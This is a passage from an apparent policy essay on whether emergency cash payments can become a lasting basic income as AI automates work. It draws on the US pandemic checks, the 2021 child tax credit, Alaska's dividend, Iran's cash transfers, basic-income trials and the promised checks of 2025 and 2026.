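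Both models include this conflict between competition and revenue. Nayebi finds that a monopoly makes payments easier to fund because there is more profit to tax, but does not recommend one. In Wossnig's simulation, competition is as effective as a tax at stopping foreign owners from buying up the country, but it gives the government no extra revenue. Competition may still appeal to an importing country, because supporting open models is less likely to provoke American tariffs than taxing American companies is.

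Lower prices also reduce the income people need, though they do little for someone who has lost a salary and spends most of what is left on rent. Competition is therefore a good reason not to make a permanent income depend on AI profits, but people would still need the income. A government that funded it mainly by taxing consumption could let prices fall and still make the payments, and any tax on AI profits would be extra revenue.

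## Whether temporary payments become a permanent income

A country could finance a modest permanent income from ordinary taxes, but its legislature would still have to enact one. Musk and Diamandis expect emergency checks to lead to a universal high income, but neither explains who would make that happen. American experience suggests that it would not happen by itself. The large pandemic cash programs all ended, and the checks that President Trump promised the general public in 2025 and 2026 never arrived. Alaska's yearly payment has lasted since 1982 because it has its own source of money, but politicians have cut it well below the amount set by the state's formula.

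### How the pandemic payments ended

Each of the three stimulus laws authorized a single payment, so the checks stopped when Congress did not pass a fourth law, without any vote to end them. Support had narrowed by then. The Senate passed the first law by 96 votes to 0, the second by 92 to 6, and the third by 50 to 49, with no Republican in favor. The laws contained much besides the checks, so these votes are only a rough guide to what senators thought of the payments.

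For a few months, one payment created pressure for the next. When Congress settled on $600 payments in December 2020, Trump demanded $2,000. The House voted 275 to 134 for the increase, but the Senate's Republican leaders blocked it. Democrats campaigned in the Georgia runoffs on paying the remaining $1,400, and did so after they won. In March 2021, 21 senators asked President Biden for recurring payments until the economy recovered. He did not propose any, and the case for another check weakened as jobs came back and prices rose.

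About half the states stopped paying the $300 weekly unemployment supplement early, in the summer of 2021, and most of their governors argued that it kept people from taking jobs. It expired in the other states in September.

### Why the monthly child payments lapsed

The monthly child tax credit came closest to becoming permanent. In November 2021 it reached the families of roughly 61 million children, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *If Congress Fails to Act, Monthly Child Tax Credit Payments Will Stop*. Biden's Build Back Better bill would have extended it for one year, and the House passed the bill by 220 votes to 213. The Senate was evenly divided, so Democrats needed the vote of Joe Manchin of West Virginia, who announced in December that he would vote no. The credit expired on December 31, and the Senate never voted on the bill.

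Manchin objected partly because the 2021 credit had no work requirement. Under the old credit, a parent with no earnings got nothing, and the amount rose with earnings above $2,500 a year. The 2021 version paid the full amount to parents who earned nothing, so a parent who quit a job no longer lost the credit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that Manchin would have accepted a version with a work requirement, but that this would have excluded millions of children.

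The economists Kevin Corinth, Bruce Meyer and colleagues predicted that a permanent credit of this kind would lead 1.5 million parents to stop working. Studies of the six monthly payments mostly found no clear fall in employment. These findings don't refute the prediction, because few parents would leave a job over a payment that might end in December.

In his written statement, Manchin put more weight on inflation and the bill's cost, PBS noted. He thought a one-year extension hid the true price of a credit that could become permanent. His concern was reasonable, since the Congressional Budget Office estimated that ten years of the larger credit would cost about $1.6 trillion, compared with nearly $2 trillion for the whole bill. Many supporters hoped that families would grow attached to the payments and that no later Congress would dare to stop them. More than 36 million families received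 the December payment, but Congress did not restore the payments after they ended.

Because the payments had an expiry date, Manchin could end them by withholding his vote to extend them. If the 2021 law had made them permanent, opponents would have needed a majority in both chambers and the president's signature to end them.

Congress later made a child credit permanent, but the credit rewards work, and parents with no earnings still get nothing. In 2025 Congress raised it to $2,200 a year per child and tied it to inflation.

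### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend every year since 1982. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties and related revenue into a Permanent Fund, which the state may invest but not spend. The fund held $89.3 billion in April 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *A Legacy of Stewardship for Generations*. That is about $120,000 per resident, so paying out 4 percent a year would give each Alaskan only about $4,800.

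The constitution protects the fund but not the dividend. A state law sets the amount, using a formula that Winfree (2017), in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, explains in a ruling for the state's supreme court:

dividend = 0.5 × 0.21 × net income over the last five years ÷ number of eligible residents

If the fund earned $22 billion over five years and 600,000 people qualified, each would receive $3,850. Averaging over five years keeps one bad year in the markets from eliminating the payment.

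Fortune (2025) reported that supporters hoped a yearly check would give Alaskans a personal interest in defending the fund. This seems to have worked for a long time. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent of voters rejected using some of the fund's earnings for government spending, and the state followed the formula for the checks until 2015.

In 2016, when Alaska was short of oil revenue, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the $1.36 billion that legislators had approved for dividends. Each resident received $1,022. One current and two former legislators sued and lost. The state's constitution generally forbids reserving revenue for a particular purpose, and the court ruled that the 1976 exception covers money going into the fund but not the income it earns. The court therefore concluded that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding", as quoted by iNFOnews.ca.

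Legislators have usually cut the dividend since then to balance the budget, according to News From The States. The Juneau Empire reported that the dividend reached a record $3,284 in 2022, including an energy payment, and that the state House rejected a constitutional guarantee in 2024. In 2026 Governor Mike Dunleavy asked for the formula amount of roughly $3,800. The House voted 21 to 19 for a budget that included $1,000 plus $200 of energy relief and put much of an oil windfall into schools and other services, according to the Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote*. Consumer prices have more than tripled since 1982, so $1,200 buys about a third of what the first $1,000 check did.

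Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column*, puts the gap between the dividend formula and the 2026 payment at $1.8 billion and calls it a tax on Alaskans. A cut of $2,700 per person costs a family of four $10,800, which is 27 percent of a $40,000 income but under 3 percent of a $400,000 income. This unequal burden is a strong argument against balancing a budget by cutting equal payments. But the fund provides more than half of the state's unrestricted revenue, so a full dividend would require other taxes or fewer services. Walker, running for governor again in 2026, proposed ending the dividend with a final payment of $10,000 (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*).

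### Iran and the Marshall Islands

Iran's national cash payment lost value even though its amount was never cut. In December 2010 the government sharply raised the prices of fuel, electricity and bread, which it had kept far below cost, and began paying households 455,000 rials a month per member. That was about $45 per person at the time, and a typical household's payments came to more than a quarter of its income. Over 70 million people received the payments.

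Iran's payments cost more than the government raised from higher prices, and it borrowed from the central bank to cover part of the difference. It then left the amount unchanged for more than a decade. Consumer prices rose roughly sevenfold in the first ten years, so the payment lost about 85 percent of its purchasing power. International sanctions caused much of that inflation, so Iran is poor evidence that cash payments drive up prices. When the government removed another subsidy in 2022, it introduced larger payments that excluded the richest households.

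The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 40,000 people, began paying every resident citizen about $200 a quarter in November 2025. That is about $800 a year, enough to supplement a wage but not to replace it. The money comes from a trust fund that the United States finances under an agreement with the country, partly as compensation for American nuclear tests. Having a separate fund should make the payments easier to sustain, as in Alaska, but one year is too short to tell.

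### Checks that Americans were promised in 2025 and 2026

The $5,000 checks from Musk's cost-cutting drive never arrived. In November 2025 Trump promised a "dividend" of at least $2,000, funded by tariffs, to everyone except people with high incomes. Gore (2025), in *Experts Raise Doubts About Trump's Dividend Payment Proposal*, found no plan that Congress had approved, and experts said the tariffs did not raise enough to pay for it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that the dividend could simply be tax cuts already on the president's agenda. Ten months later nobody had received a check, according to ABC News' *Trump promised $2,000 tariff 'dividends,' but they still haven't materialized* (2026).

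In September 2026, Trump promised $5,000 to every adult citizen if Republicans kept both chambers of Congress. The payments would have cost about $1.22 trillion, or nearly 4 percent of GDP. Trump said economic growth could pay for them and Vice President JD Vance pointed to tariffs, but neither gave a detailed plan, according to Matthews (2026), in *Donald Trump dangles $5,000 checks in last speech before midterms*. Several Republicans in Congress opposed the idea, and Trump and lawmakers disagreed about whether it needed congressional approval (Goddard, 2026, *Trump $5,000 'Dividend' Check Faces Pushback*).

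Trump's promise of $5,000 to every adult lapsed when Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. In *Trump promised every adult $5,000 if Republicans kept control of Congress*, Gioino (2026) cites a survey in which 57 percent of registered voters doubted that he would pay even if Republicans won.

The $1,776 payments that Trump sent to members of the military did arrive, but they are a weak precedent for Musk's checks to everybody. Congress had already appropriated the money, for military housing, and the payments went to fewer than 1.5 million people.

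Both parties have now campaigned on sending checks, so more may well follow. But people can't rely on these payments when planning for a mortgage, because the payments depend on who wins the next election.

### What regular payments do to work

The fear that people will stop working has shaped most of these disputes. The best American evidence comes from the experiment that Altman backed. Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues randomly assigned 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020, and a comparison group of 2,000 to receive $50 a month. All were between 21 and 40, had low incomes, and lived in Texas or Illinois.

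In the results published in 2024, recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labor force. Excluding the payments, their yearly income was about $1,500 lower. They received $11,400 a year more in payments than the comparison group, so each extra dollar reduced their other income by about 13 cents. Their partners reduced their work by a similar number of hours. Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure, and the researchers found no sign that the money helped them get better jobs.

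Manchin was therefore right about the direction of the effect but exaggerated its size. Most recipients kept working and still had far more money than before. Supporters hoped that a basic income would lead people into training and better jobs, but there is less evidence for this.

A German trial seemed more encouraging. The nonprofit Mein Grundeinkommen paid 122 people €1,200 a month for three years, and the German Institute for Economic Research helped study them. The recipients were 21 to 40, lived alone and had low to middle incomes. According to results published in 2025, they worked about 40 hours a week on average, the same as a comparison group of about 1,580 people. The recipients were also more satisfied with their lives and more likely to change jobs than the comparison group.

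The German trial was too small to contradict the American one. If weekly hours typically differ from the average by about 12, a simple comparison of groups this size has a margin of error of about 2 hours either way, so it could easily miss a reduction of 1.3 hours.

Payments to whole populations have had small effects on work too. Marinescu and the economist Damon Jones found that Alaska's dividend did not reduce overall employment, though it raised the share of people working part-time by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that residents' extra spending created jobs, which offset any tendency to work less. In Iran, the economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei found no general fall in work after the cash payments began. Both studies cover payments too small for most people to live on.

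### If the economy no longer needs the workers

More trials of the same kind would not settle how people would behave after mass automation. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* that American cities and states have run 163 pilots, 41 of them still active in early 2026. Nearly all the pilots gave money to a few people in an economy where employers still wanted to hire.

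Someone in a three-year trial has good reasons to keep a job, since the payments will end and a gap in employment may hurt later. If the payments were permanent and the occupation were disappearing, those reasons would be weaker. During a trial, the recipients' friends also still go to work, local wages stay the same, and nobody nearby pays higher taxes to fund it. A national program would change all of this, so it could reduce work by much more than the trials suggest.

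But people working less would also do less harm to the economy once machines can do their jobs. When a recipient in Texas works an hour less today, the economy loses what that person would have produced. If a machine could do the same job for less, the economy would lose almost nothing. Once people are competing for a few remaining jobs, a payment that leads some of them to stay home would help the rest. A work requirement would make little sense in that economy, because it would cut off the people who had lost their work to machines.

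The transition would be the difficult period, because Musk expects AI to replace office workers before robots can replace nurses, electricians and builders. Diamandis's $3,000 a month is three times the payment in the American trial. If the effect on working hours grew in proportion, people would work about four hours a week less, including in jobs that machines could not yet do. Employers would have to raise wages in those jobs, which would benefit the workers but push up the price of care and housing. Limiting the payment to displaced workers would reduce this problem, but it would give them a reason not to retrain as electricians.

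### What would make a payment last

| Payment | Rises with prices | Has its own revenue | Who receives it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stimulus checks | No | No | Most households | Ended after three rounds |
| Monthly child credit, 2021 | No | No | Most families with children | Ended after six months |
| Alaska's dividend | No, it depends on fund earnings and a yearly vote | Yes | Nearly all residents | Still paid, but far below the formula |
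| Iran's cash payment | No | Partly | Nearly everyone at first | Lost most of its value |
| US Social Security pensions | Yes | Yes, mainly a payroll tax | Most retired workers | Paid monthly since 1940 |

Broad eligibility helps a payment win support but has not been enough to make one last. The child credit reached most families with children and still lapsed. Social Security also has broad eligibility, but it adds automatic increases, a dedicated payroll tax that no longer covers the full cost, and a legal right to benefits that continues unless Congress votes to change it.

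Musk's checks would have broad eligibility, but without a law that fixed the amount, each check would depend on the president and Congress of the day. Funding them with newly created money would remove the need for a dedicated tax, but officials would have to shrink or stop the checks whenever inflation rose, even when people had no other income.

Indexing the payment matters even if Musk is right that prices will eventually fall. On the late-growth path described earlier, with the money supply growing 20 percent a year, prices rise to about 2.5 times today's level by year seven. A fixed payment of $3,000 a month would then buy about as much as $1,200 does now. By year ten, after prices had fallen, it would buy about as much as $5,500 does now. The payment would therefore be worth least when displaced workers most needed it. Tying it only to consumer prices would avoid that loss, but its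 buying power would never grow. To share in the abundance, people would need a payment tied to output per person, with a rule that kept it from falling behind prices.

### The case for letting emergency payments end

There is a good argument that the pandemic payments ended as they should have. They replaced income people had lost in a shock, and by the summer of 2022 employment had recovered. A $1,400 check every three months would have cost about $1.6 trillion a year, roughly 7 percent of GDP at the time, and would have added to spending while inflation was already high. Most of the money would have gone to people who had their jobs back.

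A believable end date also makes emergency aid easier to pass. Republican senators voted for the first two rounds of checks, and some would probably have refused if they had expected a permanent income to follow. If supporters of basic income treat every emergency payment as a step toward a permanent one, they give opponents a reason to block the next payment at a time when people may need it within weeks.

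This argument is weaker for automation because the lost jobs may not come back. A fixed end date could arrive while automation was still displacing more workers, and sudden cuts in support have often led to unrest. Tying the end of payments to employment and wages would be safer than setting a date. Congress could pass a law that would automatically stop emergency checks when employment and wages recovered, and start a smaller, indexed payment, funded by its own tax, if they had not recovered after three years.
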